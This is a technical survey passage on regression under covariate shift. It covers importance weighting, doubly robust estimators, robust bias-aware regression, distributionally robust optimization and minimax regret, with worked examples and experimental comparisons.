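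An unbounded ratio does not always reduce the effective sample size by much, however. *Optimally Tackling Covariate Shift in RKHS-Based Nonparametric Regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2023) gives the example of a N(0,1) target and a normal source with the same mean and variance 0.9. The ratio grows without limit in the tails, but E_P[w²] is only about 1.006, so 1,000 observations have an effective sample size of about 994.

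### Smooth functions and truncated weights

Ma and colleagues work out when kernel ridge regression needs weights. The method chooses the function f in a space of smooth functions that minimises the average squared error on the source plus λ‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ grows with the roughness of f. Ma and colleagues assume that f* belongs to this space, so the class is correct. But the space may have infinitely many dimensions, in which case the results for parametric models do not apply.

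Suppose first that w never exceeds C. They prove that, with high probability, the unweighted fit has a target error of at most

4λC‖f*‖² + 80σ²C · (log n / n) · Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λC).

The first term bounds the squared bias and the second bounds the variance. The μⱼ are the kernel's eigenvalues, which fall faster in spaces of smoother functions. A larger C makes bias add more to the error, so the best penalty λ is smaller than it would be without a shift. If μⱼ falls like 1/j², the best λ is proportional to C^(−1/3) and the error to C^(2/3). With C = 8, for example, the best penalty is half as large and the error four times as large as without a shift, and about eight times as much data would offset the increase in error.

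Ma and colleagues also prove that for some pairs of source and target with this C, no estimator can improve on the rate by more than a logarithmic factor, even one that uses the exact density ratio. When the ratio is bounded, the learner therefore needs information about the target only to choose λ, and the single number C is enough for that. But a learner who tunes λ for the source alone will tend to choose too large a penalty.

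The form of the penalty also matters. An alternative to penalising the norm is to run ERM over all functions with norm at most 1, where f* has norm 1. Without a shift, this works as well as ridge regression. Under covariate shift, Ma and colleagues construct cases with μⱼ of at most 1/j² in which its error is at least of order C³/n². If C grows like n^(2/3), that error never vanishes, whereas the error of tuned ridge regression falls roughly like n^(−2/9). A strict limit on the norm forces a trade-off between errors at different inputs, and ERM favours accuracy at inputs that are common in the source. Ridge regression with a small penalty avoids this problem by fitting functions rougher than f*. In simulations with 8,000 to 128,000 observations, the norm of the best ridge fit grew steadily with C.

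When w has no upper bound but E_P[w²] is at most some V², Ma and colleagues switch to weighted ridge regression and truncate the weights at √(nV²). This achieves the same rates as before with V² in place of C, up to logarithmic factors. For the shift from N(0,1) to N(2,1) with 1,000 observations, the cap is about 234, and only about one source input in 10,000 has a larger weight. The theorem assumes that w is known and that the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded.

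Feng and colleagues extend these results to other losses, including those for estimating quantiles. They show that the unweighted fit still converges to the truth when only E_P[w²] is finite. In a finite-dimensional space, their upper bound on its error is of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithms, compared with 1/n for truncated weights. The slower rate may reflect the method of proof more than the estimator. For linear regression, which is finite-dimensional, the results of Ge and colleagues give a rate of 1/n without any weights.

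### Adding a pilot regression

All of this becomes harder when the learner has only an estimate ŵ of the density ratio, because errors in ŵ pass directly into the weighted risk. A doubly robust estimator reduces the problem by adding a preliminary, or pilot, regression f̂₀. Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, combined the residuals of a pilot regression with weights from kernel mean matching, and proved rates at least as good as the best known for either part alone. The estimator of Kato (2023), in *Robust Covariate Shift Adaptation for Density-Ratio Estimation*, minimises

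(1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)[(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² − (f̂₀(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²] + (1/m) Σ (f̂₀(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ))².

The second sum uses the pilot's predictions in place of the missing target outputs. The first sum corrects the pilot's mistakes with the source outputs.

Expanding the squares shows why this helps. Suppose ŵ and f̂₀ come from separate data. Apart from terms that do not involve f, the expected value of the whole expression differs from R_Q(f) by

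2E_P[(w(X) − ŵ(X)) · f(X) · (f*(X) − f̂₀(X))].

The bias contains the product of the errors in the ratio and the pilot, so it vanishes if either is exactly right and is small if both are fairly accurate.

Earlier theory for this estimator covered only the limit of infinite data, but *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* gives bounds for finite samples. If outputs and predictors lie between −1 and 1 and the class contains f*, the target excess risk is at most 4 times the product of the root-mean-square errors of the ratio and the pilot, plus terms for sampling error and the complexity of the class. For neural networks with bounded weights, these added terms are of order 1/√n + 1/√m. If the ratio error and the pilot error both fall like n^(−1/4), their product falls like n^(−1/2). The corresponding bound for plain weighting contains the ratio error instead of the product,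 so it would fall only like n^(−1/4).

These bounds assume that the class is correct, which is when weighting is least necessary. The bias formula above does not use that assumption, so the repair should also work when the class is wrong, but the 2025 theorems do not prove this. Large weights also remain a problem with the pilot, because even a perfect pilot leaves the noise in Y, and the estimator multiplies that noise by ŵ.

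### Robust bias-aware regression

In *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016), Chen, Monfort and colleagues object to reweighting on different grounds, arguing that it relies on strong assumptions to extrapolate from the source and can go badly wrong. Their alternative, robust bias-aware regression, is also a worst-case method, but its adversary chooses the distribution of Y given X rather than the inputs, because the learner already knows where the target inputs lie. The true relation is still the same in source and target, and the adversary's choices reflect the uncertainty about it that remains after seeing the source data.

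Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, set out the game as follows. The learner picks a conditional distribution P̂(y|x), and the adversary picks another, G(y|x). The learner also names a base distribution P₀(y|x), its default prediction when it has no relevant data. The loss is

E[−log(P̂(Y|X)/P₀(Y|X))],

with X drawn from the target and Y from G. The adversary must respect the source data: for a chosen list of statistics Φ(x, y), the average of Φ over source inputs and outputs from G must match the average in the source sample. A small tolerance allows for sampling error.

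The loss is linear in G and convex in P̂, so the learner and the adversary can swap their order of play without changing the value of the game. If the learner plays second, its best reply is P̂ = G, because the logarithmic loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution. The loss then becomes minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from G to P₀ over the target inputs. The adversary therefore chooses the G closest to P₀ on the target, among those that match the statistics on the source.

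Let θ be the multipliers for the matching conditions, and let ν(x) be the multiplier that makes G integrate to one at x. Setting the derivative with respect to G(y|x) to zero gives

q(x)[log(G(y|x)/P₀(y|x)) + 1] − p(x) θᵀΦ(x, y) + ν(x) = 0.

Dividing by q(x) and solving for G, which equals P̂, gives

P̂(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) · exp( (p(x)/q(x)) θᵀΦ(x, y) ).

The ratio p/q is the inverse of the importance weight. Where source data are sparse relative to target data, p/q is close to zero, the exponential is close to one, and the prediction is close to P₀.

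The usual version of the method uses y² and yφ(x) as statistics, where φ(x) is a vector of features, and a normal base distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The prediction is then normal too. Write θᵀΦ as −ay²/2 + y·bᵀφ(x), with a > 0, and let m(x) = bᵀφ(x)/a. The predicted mean is

k(x) m(x) + (1 − k(x)) μ₀, where k(x) = a / (a + w(x)/σ₀²),

and the predicted variance is (1 − k(x))σ₀². The method thus mixes a fitted function with the default mean, and its confidence falls as w(x) rises.

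Training needs no importance weights because the derivative of the target loss with respect to θ contains the factor p/q, which turns an average over the target into an average over the source. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart stress that their method estimates the gradient of the target loss from source data, whereas importance weighting approximates the loss itself. In regression, training stops when the residuals are uncorrelated with the features over the source sample and the predicted second moment of Y matches the observed one.

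The game also gives a guarantee that holds even if the model class is wrong. A divergence is never negative, so the worst-case loss is at most zero. If the source averages are exact, the true distribution of Y given X is one of the adversary's options. The robust prediction's logarithmic loss, averaged over the target, is therefore no higher than that of P₀, though this guarantee is weak if P₀ is a poor guess.

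### Inputs that the source rarely covers

The two methods treat a rare source input in opposite ways. The table again uses a N(0,1) source and a N(2,1) target, with a base distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 and, for illustration, a fitted value of a = 1.

| Input x | Source inputs above x, per 1,000 | Importance weight w(x) | Share k(x) of the fitted function | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
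| 0 | 500 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 159 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 23 | 7.4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 55 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

In the weighted fit, a source observation at x = 3 counts as much as 55 average ones, so the fit bends towards it, including its noise. The robust prediction at x = 3 takes only 2% from the fitted function and 98% from the default. If the true relation is f*(x) = x, the default is wrong by 3 there, while an ordinary line fitted to the source would have predicted well. If the relation flattens or reverses beyond x = 2, that line could be far off, while the default at least has a large variance, which indicates that the prediction is uncertain.

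How far the method retreats depends on how noisy the outputs are. When the source outputs lie close to a function of the chosen features, training produces a larger a. With a = 100, the fitted function's share at x = 3 would be 0.65. The share does not depend directly on n, and with a fixed list of features, more source data need not make the method retreat less.

Liu, Fathony and Ziebart identify the choice of features as the method's main weakness. With few statistics to match, the adversary can satisfy them mostly at inputs where the target is rare, which leaves predictions on the target needlessly vague. In a classification example where 50/50 predictions would score a loss of 1, adding second- and third-order features to the first-order ones reduced the loss on the target from 0.74 to 0.53 and the average uncertainty of the predictions from 0.93 to 0.73. The extra features helped even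 though the true boundary between the classes was a straight line, because they restrict the adversary. A kernel supplies many such features, and Liu, Fathony and Ziebart prove that with a sufficiently rich kernel the method converges to the best classifier.

Where the source produced no data, importance weights are undefined and a weighted model extrapolates from its functional form, while the robust method returns P₀. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* notes that both approaches can perform poorly when the two distributions cover different regions or their ratios are large, and proposes weighting training and test samples together.

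### A pendulum, a drone and logged decisions

A cautious method suits robots that gather their own training data. In 2019, Liu, Shi and colleagues tested robust regression on two simulated machines, an inverted pendulum in wind and a landing drone disturbed by air pushed back from the ground. Each machine's equations of motion contained an unknown force, which the drone simulator took from a neural network trained on real flight data. The physics never changes, but each new manoeuvre visits states that earlier ones did not, so the data from past manoeuvres are the source and the states on a proposed manoeuvre are the target.

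In each round, the algorithm predicted the unknown force along every candidate path and computed how far the machine might stray from it. It discarded any path whose worst case broke a safety limit. The pendulum had to keep its angle below 1.5 radians, and the drone had to land below a set speed. The machine then followed the most ambitious remaining path, and the algorithm retrained on the new data.

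Both machines began with gentle movements and progressed to more aggressive ones without leaving the safe region. The drone eventually landed faster than it did with versions of the algorithm based on Gaussian processes, which also predict a mean and a variance and are the standard tool for such problems. Liu, Shi and colleagues found the Gaussian processes hard to tune, particularly for forces in three dimensions, so part of the advantage may be due to tuning.

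The setting was also favourable, because the algorithm chose its own targets and kept the density ratio small by staying close to past data. Its safety check used a multiple of the predicted standard deviation instead of the error bounds that Liu, Shi and colleagues derived. One step in the proof of those bounds replaces (y − ŷ)² with |y² − ŷ²|, which can be smaller than (y − ŷ)² when y and the prediction ŷ have opposite signs, so the bounds need a further assumption.

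Guo and colleagues later ran a much broader comparison on the problem of evaluating a new decision rule using records of an old one. The input is a situation together with the action taken, the output is the reward, and the new rule picks different actions. They built test problems from nine public classification datasets, with rewards of 0 or 1, and varied both the rules and the distribution of situations across 1,260 conditions. The table shows the number of conditions in which each family of methods had the lowest error. Each family is represented by its best member, and the regression families include doubly robust versions.

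| Family | Density ratio known | Density ratio estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting alone | 40 | 60 |
| Ordinary regression | 148 | 265 |
| Robust regression, ratio set to 1 | 93 | 84 |
| Robust regression, ratio for actions only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression, full ratio | 607 | 161 |

When the density ratio was known, the two families that use it with robust regression won 78% of the conditions, and the full correction did best. When Guo and colleagues had to estimate the ratio, the full correction fell from 607 wins to 161. Most of the lost wins went to the version that left out the shift in situations and so had less to estimate, though ordinary regression also gained. Knowing the target inputs therefore helps less than knowing the density ratio, and a deliberately partial correction can beat the full one when the estimates are poor.

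In the same experiments, the doubly robust correction helped less often when the old rule almost always chose the same action. In one set of 36 conditions, where the rule chose one action with probability 0.91, adding normalised weighted residuals to robust regression improved on robust regression alone in 30. When that probability rose to 0.99, the records contained very little about the other actions, and the weighted residuals helped in only 18.

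## The case for guarding against reweighted populations

A learner without target inputs cannot estimate the density ratio, but may still be able to put an upper bound on it. For example, a health service might train one model on all its patients and expect to use it at clinics that each serve at least a tenth of them, without knowing which patients each clinic serves. The density ratio is then at most 10, and this bound is enough to define an ambiguity set for DRO.

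### Subpopulations and divergence balls

Let the source be a mixture, P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′, where the subpopulation Q makes up a fraction α of the source. Then αQ never exceeds P, so the density ratio w of Q to P is at most 1/α. If Q is a tenth of the patients, for example, w is at most 10. Conversely, if w never exceeds 1/α, then removing αQ from P and rescaling what remains gives a proper distribution. Guarding against every subpopulation of size at least α is therefore the same as guarding against every reweighting with w ≤ 1/α.

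Other ambiguity sets limit the weights on average. An f-divergence measures how far Q is from P by E_P[ψ(w)], where ψ is a convex function with ψ(1) = 0. (The f in the name refers to this function, written ψ here because f already denotes a predictor.) Taking ψ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence, which equals E_P[w²] − 1 and so depends on the same quantity that determines the effective sample size in importance weighting. Taking ψ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A divergence ball of radius ρ contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most ρ.

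*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) studies divergence balls in which ψ(t) grows like t^k. A smaller k gives a larger ball because very large weights on rare inputs add less to the divergence. The subpopulation set is the limiting case in which ψ is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it.

The χ² ball shows most simply what DRO penalises. Let r(x) be the conditional risk of a predictor at input x. For weights that depend only on x and average one,

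E_P[w r] = E_P[r] + E_P[(w − 1)(r − E_P[r])] ≤ E_P[r] + √(ρ · Var_P(r(X))),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when w − 1 is proportional to r − E_P[r], which is possible as long as the radius is small enough to keep all the weights non-negative. The robust fit therefore minimises the average risk plus a multiple of its standard deviation across inputs.

### The worst fraction of the inputs

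For the subpopulation set, a similar argument leads to the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Write (z)₊ for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Since the weights average one, any number η satisfies

E_P[w r] = η + E_P[w (r − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E_P[(r − η)₊].

The adversary reaches this bound by putting weight 1/α on the inputs with the highest conditional risk, up to a total fraction α of the source, and zero on the rest. The matching η is the risk at the edge of that fraction. Therefore

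sup over w ≤ 1/α of E_P[w r] = min over η of { η + (1/α) E_P[(r(X) − η)₊] }.

The right-hand side is the dual form of CVaR, the average conditional risk over the worst fraction α of the inputs. It replaces a min-max problem with a single minimisation over the predictor and η. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, this problem is convex too.

A computer can also solve the original min-max problem by alternating between two steps. It finds the worst weights for the current model, which for CVaR means ranking the inputs by risk, and then moves the model a small step down the gradient of the loss under those weights. This works because the gradient of the worst-case risk equals the gradient of the ordinary risk under the worst weights, provided those weights are unique. Duchi and Namkoong used this method for data sets of about 1,000 to 100,000 observations and solved the dual directly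 for smaller ones.

The steps have to be small. The earlier example, with inputs 1 and 2, outputs 1 and 4, and lines through the origin, shows why when the adversary can use any weights. ERM gives a starting slope of b = 1.31, where the error is larger at input 2. If the learner refits completely to the worst weights, b jumps to 2. The error is then larger at input 1, so the next refit gives b = 1, and the one after that returns to 2. The slope keeps alternating between 1 and 2 and never reaches the minimax value of 5/3. It settles there if the steps shrink gradually.

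### Keeping the adversary to the inputs

Duchi and Namkoong let their adversary reweight pairs of inputs and outputs, so their method is joint DRO. The worst fraction α then consists of the pairs with the highest individual losses. If those losses come from noise, the fit can move away from a relation it would otherwise have learned correctly.

Suppose the noise is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1 at every input, so it has mean zero and variance 9. Let the class contain f* + c for every constant c. The squared loss is (1 + c)² when the noise is −1 and (9 − c)² when it is +9. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the pairs are all +9 outcomes as long as c is below 4, so raising c lowers the worst-case loss. At c = 4 both losses are 25, and beyond that the −1 outcomes have the larger loss, which grows with c. Joint DRO therefore selects f* + 4.

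Marginal DRO averages over the noise first. The conditional risk is c² + 9 at every input, which is lowest at c = 0, so the fit stays at f*. Under any covariate shift, the joint fit has a risk of 25, while f* has a risk of 9. A larger α reduces the joint fit's error without removing it. For α between 0.2 and 1, the joint fit is too high by (1 − α)/α, which is 1 when α is one half.

Skewed noise causes the problem here. Duchi and Namkoong show that joint DRO avoids it in a well-specified linear model if the noise at each input is symmetric with a single peak at zero. Moving the prediction away from the true mean then cannot reduce the probability of an error above any given size, so the true coefficients remain optimal for every f-divergence ball. A finite-sample estimate may still be less precise than ordinary least squares.

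Joint DRO also does well when there is little noise for the adversary to exploit. In one simulation, the output was linear in five inputs, except that the slope on the first input rose by one in the top 5% of its range, and the noise variance was only 0.01. With 2,000 observations, joint DRO lowered the 90th percentile of the losses and raised the average loss slightly.

Hidden groups are another reason to use the joint CVaR fit. Duchi and Namkoong prove that when the data mix several groups with different linear relations, this fit approaches the best fit for the worst group as α falls to zero, even though the learner never sees the group labels. But a target drawn from one group would involve a concept shift, so this protection is useful only if the relation may change.

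When the groups are known, group DRO restricts the adversary to mixtures of the K group distributions and minimises the worst risk over those mixtures. As *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) points out, the risk is linear in the mixing weights, so the maximum is always reached at a single group. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) follows a 2020 formulation by Sagawa and colleagues and lists uses in healthcare, recommendation systems and language processing.

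If the groups differ only in their inputs, group DRO guards against a small family of covariate shifts. The learner can estimate each group's risk with a simple average, because noise evens out over a whole group. But a target population may cut across the groups. If the groups are regions, for example, a model that does well in every region may still do badly for elderly patients in all of them.

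### Estimating the conditional risk

Marginal DRO covers subpopulations that cut across known groups, but it needs the conditional risk at each input. If the learner can observe m outputs at each of n inputs, it can estimate this risk by averaging the losses at each input. Duchi and colleagues show that the error in the estimated worst-case risk is then of order 1/(α√min(m, n)) for a bounded loss. Such repeated observations are possible when several people can label the same image, but not for a patient's outcome that occurs only once, as is usually the case.

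With one output per input, the distinction between the two kinds of adversary disappears in the sample. Choosing a weight for each input is the same as choosing a weight for each pair, so an adversary with free choice of w(x) can again pick out the noisiest observations. The learner has to make neighbouring inputs share similar weights. Duchi and colleagues start from the identity

E_P[(r(X) − η)₊] = sup over h of E_P[h(X)(ℓ(X, Y) − η)],

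where ℓ is the loss on a single pair and h is any function of the input with values between 0 and 1. The best h equals 1 where the conditional risk exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side contains only individual losses, so sample averages can estimate it if h comes from a restricted class.

Their main assumption is that the conditional risk is Lipschitz, meaning that it differs between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. They also replace the average of (r − η)₊ in the dual with (E_P[(r − η)₊^p])^(1/p), where 1 < p ≤ 2. The best h then rises gradually with the risk instead of jumping from 0 to 1, so a class of smooth functions can contain it. However, the new objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

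The sample version is a convex problem if the loss is convex. It allows loss to move from one observation to another, with a penalty proportional to a power of the distance between their inputs. The objective also penalises any loss that remains above η. A large loss caused by noise can be spread over nearby observations with small losses for little penalty, but this is not possible in a region where every loss is large. If there is no penalty for moving loss, the method reduces to ERM, and if the penalty is so large that no loss moves, it becomes joint DRO. The problem has a variable for each ordered pair of observations, or about a million for a sample of 1,000.

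The guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With d inputs, the worst-case risk of the fit comes within order n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)) of the lowest value of the upper bound. For ten inputs and p = 2, this gap is of order n^(−1/11), so halving it would take 2,048 times as much data. Values of p near 1 bring the upper bound closer to the true worst case but make the rate slower.

Joint DRO avoids this dependence on dimension. Duchi and Namkoong prove that its worst-case risk approaches the best possible at a rate of about 1/√n when k is at least 2 and n^(−1/3) when k = 1.5, and their lower bounds match these rates up to logarithmic factors. Restricting the shift to the inputs therefore requires more data. Duchi and colleagues suspect that their dimension-dependent rate is pessimistic, because they also show that their estimate bounds the worst-case risk from above with an error of order n^(−1/4) in any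 dimension.

The learner can narrow or widen the set of shifts the method guards against. If only some inputs can shift, such as a patient's location, the learner can let the weights depend on those inputs alone, which makes the fit less cautious. If an unmeasured variable might also shift, the learner can set a limit δ on how much that variable changes the conditional risk. Raising δ from zero moves the method gradually from marginal to joint DRO.

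### Tests of marginal DRO

In experiments reported in 2020, Duchi and colleagues first simulated data in which 15% of the inputs were negative and the rest positive. The true relation was Y = |X|, with noise of variance 1 for positive inputs only. They fit a line through the origin, using absolute error as the loss. ERM selects a slope of 1, which fits the majority but has an average error of 1 on the minority. Joint DRO puts its weight on noisy points in the majority, while marginal DRO puts its weight on the minority, where the conditional risk is high.

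They then added inputs that had no effect on the output and measured the loss over the worst 5% of the population. With up to ten inputs, marginal DRO clearly beat both other methods once there were about 500 observations. With 50 inputs it needed more than 1,000 observations, still far fewer than the theoretical rate would suggest. Its loss was at most 1.2 times that of an ideal model for every subpopulation size they tested. They chose the smoothness constant using 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 outputs each, which is unusually good information for tuning.

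A word-similarity data set provided real repeated measurements, with thirteen people rating each pair of words from 0 to 10. The data closely match the theory's setting, since the annotators saw only the words and the relation between words and ratings could plausibly stay the same across subsets. The models learned from 1,989 individual ratings, and all methods had a low average error. On the hardest 5% or so of word pairs, ERM was close to random guessing. Joint DRO cut ERM's error on those pairs by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further.

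The wine-quality test matched the method's assumptions less closely. Duchi and colleagues trained models on 1,500 red wines to predict quality scores from chemical measurements, then tested them on white wines. Marginal DRO had lower losses than ERM and joint DRO on the white wines as a whole and on their worst subsets, for smoothness constants from 0.1 to 300. This is encouraging evidence that the method is useful, but the guarantee does not explain it, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones and the relation between chemistry and quality may differ between the two.

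They also predicted reoffending, a classification task, and compared error rates for the worse-off group in each of seven demographic splits. Compared with ERM, joint DRO with p = 2 raised the error by 4 to 11 percentage points. Marginal DRO with the smaller of two smoothness constants lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 points in six splits and raised it by 0.4 points in the seventh.

### Noisy inputs under a wrong model

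An adversary that can reweight only the inputs can't single out individual noisy outputs, but it can still put more weight on inputs where the noise is high on average. This does no harm if the model class contains f*, the function to be learned. If the model is misspecified, the noise determines which of the model's errors the robust fit corrects.

In the two-input example, noise of variance 1 at input 1 lowered the minimax slope from 1.67 to 1.45. With variance 3, the minimax slope b satisfies (b − 1)² + 3 = (2b − 4)², which gives b = 1.13. The table compares this fit with ERM and with the fit that minimises worst-case regret.

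| Fit | b | Risk at input 1 | Risk at input 2 | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 3.09 | 1.92 | 3.09 | 1.92 |
| DRO | 1.13 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Minimax regret | 1.67 | 3.44 | 0.44 | 3.44 | 0.44 |

DRO lowers the worst-case risk by 0.08 compared with ERM, but it raises the squared error at input 2, the input that ERM neglects, by 1.10. Almost all of the risk at input 1 is noise that no predictor can remove.

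*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses unlabelled target inputs to guide the set of input distributions, but finds that the adversary still tilts the fit towards regions of high conditional risk in the source.

The same thing happens with groups. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider groups that may differ in their true regression functions as well as their noise. For two groups whose functions differ by an average squared distance D on the target inputs, the DRO fit is a weighted average of the two functions. Setting the groups' risks equal gives the first group a weight of

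1/2 + (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(2D),

cut off at 0 and 1. (The formula as Wang and colleagues print it lacks the 2 in front of D.) If D = 1 and the noise variances are 2 and 1, the weight is 1, so the fit copies the noisier group's function and ignores the other group.

### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang respond by replacing the risk with the regret. For squared loss and a covariate shift to Q,

R_Q(f) − min over g in F of R_Q(g) = E_Q[(f − f*)²] − min over g in F of E_Q[(g − f*)²],

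because the noise term E_Q[σ²(X)] appears in both risks and cancels. The regret of a predictor therefore does not depend on the noise at all.

For a fixed predictor, the regret is also convex in Q, since it is a linear function minus a minimum of linear functions. Its maximum over the ambiguity set is therefore at an extreme point. In the two-input example, each extreme point puts all the weight on one input. The regrets there equal the squared errors from the noiseless case, so the fit returns to b = 5/3.

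Agarwal and Zhang's guarantees cover a finite list of candidate shifts whose density ratios never exceed B. For bounded losses that do not change too sharply with the prediction, the fitted predictor's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest possible value by at most order B/√n. For squared loss and a convex class (one that contains the average of any two members), the worst-case regret is at most a constant times the lowest possible value plus a term of order B/n. Both bounds also depend on the size of the class and the logarithm of the number of candidate shifts.

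The faster rate is an advantage over DRO. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with two candidate shifts in which the worst-case risk of the DRO fit approaches its optimum no faster than about 1/√n, even with squared loss and a convex class. Regret compares two predictors on the same observations, so much of the noise also cancels in the sample.

The most extreme shift on the list still sets the error bound for all of them. Agarwal and Zhang correct this by dividing each shift's regret by a measure of how extreme the shift is, such as its largest density ratio B_w. If the class contains f*, the excess risk under each shift is then of order B_w/n, so including a severe shift no longer loosens the bound for a mild one.

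The main drawback of minimax regret is the amount of computation it requires. The proposed algorithm keeps a probability for each candidate shift and fits a predictor to the source data, weighted by the resulting mixture. It then raises the probability of the shifts under which that predictor has high regret, and repeats. The suggested number of rounds is n², so 1,000 observations would require a million weighted fits. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of candidate shifts.

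A continuous set, such as all subpopulations of size α, is even harder. For DRO, the worst subpopulation can be found by sorting the inputs, because the risk is linear in the weights. Regret is not linear, so sorting does not work. With just 20 equally likely inputs and α = 0.5, there are 184,756 extreme subpopulations to compare. Agarwal and Zhang give a simpler formula for an adversary that reweights pairs, but it does not apply to covariate shifts.

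Wang and colleagues show that minimax regret over mixtures of groups is NP-hard when the allowed mixtures form a general convex set, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. According to *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026), regret problems are intractable outside a few simple cases, and their solutions can be too optimistic because they give equal importance to the best and worst scenarios. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026), however, Nietert and Kuhn reformulate minimax regret over Wasserstein sets as a convex problem for linear regression. They prove that minimax regret attains the best possible rate, which DRO can miss by a factor that grows with the dimension.

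Wang and colleagues propose cancelling the noise with less computation by subtracting E[Y²], the risk of always predicting zero, instead of the lowest risk in the class. The resulting criterion is easy to compute for any convex set of mixtures, but it favours predictions close to zero. In the two-input example, it selects b = 1 at any noise level, which leaves a squared error of 4 at input 2. This happens because the output at input 1 is small, so predictions there can improve only slightly on zero, and the criterion optimizes only that small improvement.

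### A single neuron with arbitrary labels

Most of the efficient methods above rely on a loss that is convex in the parameters, and Agarwal and Zhang simply assume that the computer can find the best weighted fit in the class. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and even one neuron is enough to cause difficulty. A neuron predicts σ(βᵀx), where σ is a known activation function such as the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. (In this part σ is the activation function and has nothing to do with noise.)

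Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise*, give an efficient algorithm for this case. It addresses the problem

minimise over ‖β‖ ≤ W: max over Q of { E_Q[(σ(βᵀX) − Y)²] − ν · χ²(Q, P) }.

The penalty ν replaces a fixed radius, and a larger ν keeps Q closer to P. The adversary may reweight pairs of inputs and labels, and the labels may be arbitrary, so the problem is broader than covariate shift. The form of the model stays fixed. Let β* be the best parameter vector, let Q* be the worst distribution for it, and let OPT be the squared loss of β* under Q*. If a neuron produces the labels exactly, Y is a function of X, so the adversary can only shift the inputs and OPT is zero.

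### Why convex theory fails for a neuron

The loss of a ReLU neuron can be non-convex even with a single observation. If x = 1 and y = 1, a neuron with coefficient b has loss (max(0, b) − 1)². This loss is 1 for every b ≤ 0 and falls to 0 at b = 1. Its value at b = 0 is therefore greater than 0.5, the average of its values at −1 and 1, which is impossible for a convex function. Its slope is zero at every negative b, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

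Standard proofs for DRO algorithms use the fact that a convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines. But here the tangent at b = −1 is the constant 1, and the loss at b = 1 is below it. Earlier theory for non-convex DRO guarantees only that an algorithm reaches a point of zero slope, which in this example could be any negative b.

Li and colleagues replace convexity with a property they call sharpness. Under sharpness, when the distance from β to β* exceeds order √OPT, the loss of β under Q* exceeds that of β* by at least a constant times ‖β − β*‖². The algorithm can therefore always use the loss to guide its updates when it is far from the solution. The property holds only for β of length at most 2‖β*‖, so they must also prove that the algorithm never leaves this region.

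### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm starts with β = 0 and equal weights on all the observations. Each round has three steps.

1. It averages the vectors (σ(βᵀxᵢ) − yᵢ)xᵢ under the current weights, up to a constant factor. This is the gradient of the squared loss without the derivative of σ. For a ReLU that derivative is zero wherever the neuron is inactive, so leaving it out keeps the information from those observations.
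2. It adds a fraction of the change in this average since the previous round, moves β in the opposite direction, and shrinks β back to length W if necessary.
3. It chooses new weights that raise the loss, subject to the χ² penalty and a second penalty for moving far from the previous weights.

The assumptions about the inputs mostly concern Q*. Under Q*, the inputs that clearly activate the best neuron must vary in every direction, and large inputs must be exponentially rare. Gaussian distributions and many others satisfy both conditions. But a learner cannot check these conditions directly, because Q* depends on the unknown β*. The activation function must be convex and non-decreasing, with a slope that is bounded above everywhere and bounded away from zero for positive inputs.

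The penalty ν must also be large enough to keep Q* within a constant χ²-divergence of P, which rules out severe shifts. When ν is large enough, the weight on a pair with loss ℓ under Q* is 1 + (ℓ − E_P[ℓ])/(2ν), which increases linearly with the loss. Li and colleagues use this formula to show that averages under the worst reweighting of the sample are close to averages under Q*, although the sample does not come from Q*.

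With about d/ε² observations and high probability, the algorithm finds a β with

‖β − β*‖² ≤ C · OPT + ε,

where d is the number of inputs and C does not depend on d. For 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 10,000, before logarithms and factors that include high powers of W. The number of rounds is of order d log(1/ε), up to further logarithms. The squared loss of β under Q* is likewise at most a constant times OPT plus a term of order ε.

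Because of the factor C, more data do not always bring β closer to β*. If the labels contain ordinary noise, OPT is at least as large as the noise that remains under Q*, and the bound stops improving at C times that amount. If C · OPT exceeds ‖β*‖², even β = 0 satisfies the guarantee. An efficient algorithm cannot avoid some such factor, because getting within ε of OPT takes time of order d to a power that grows with 1/ε, even with Gaussian inputs and no shift. The result is strongest when the neuron fits well, and Li and colleagues note that it was new even for noise-free labels and Gaussian inputs.

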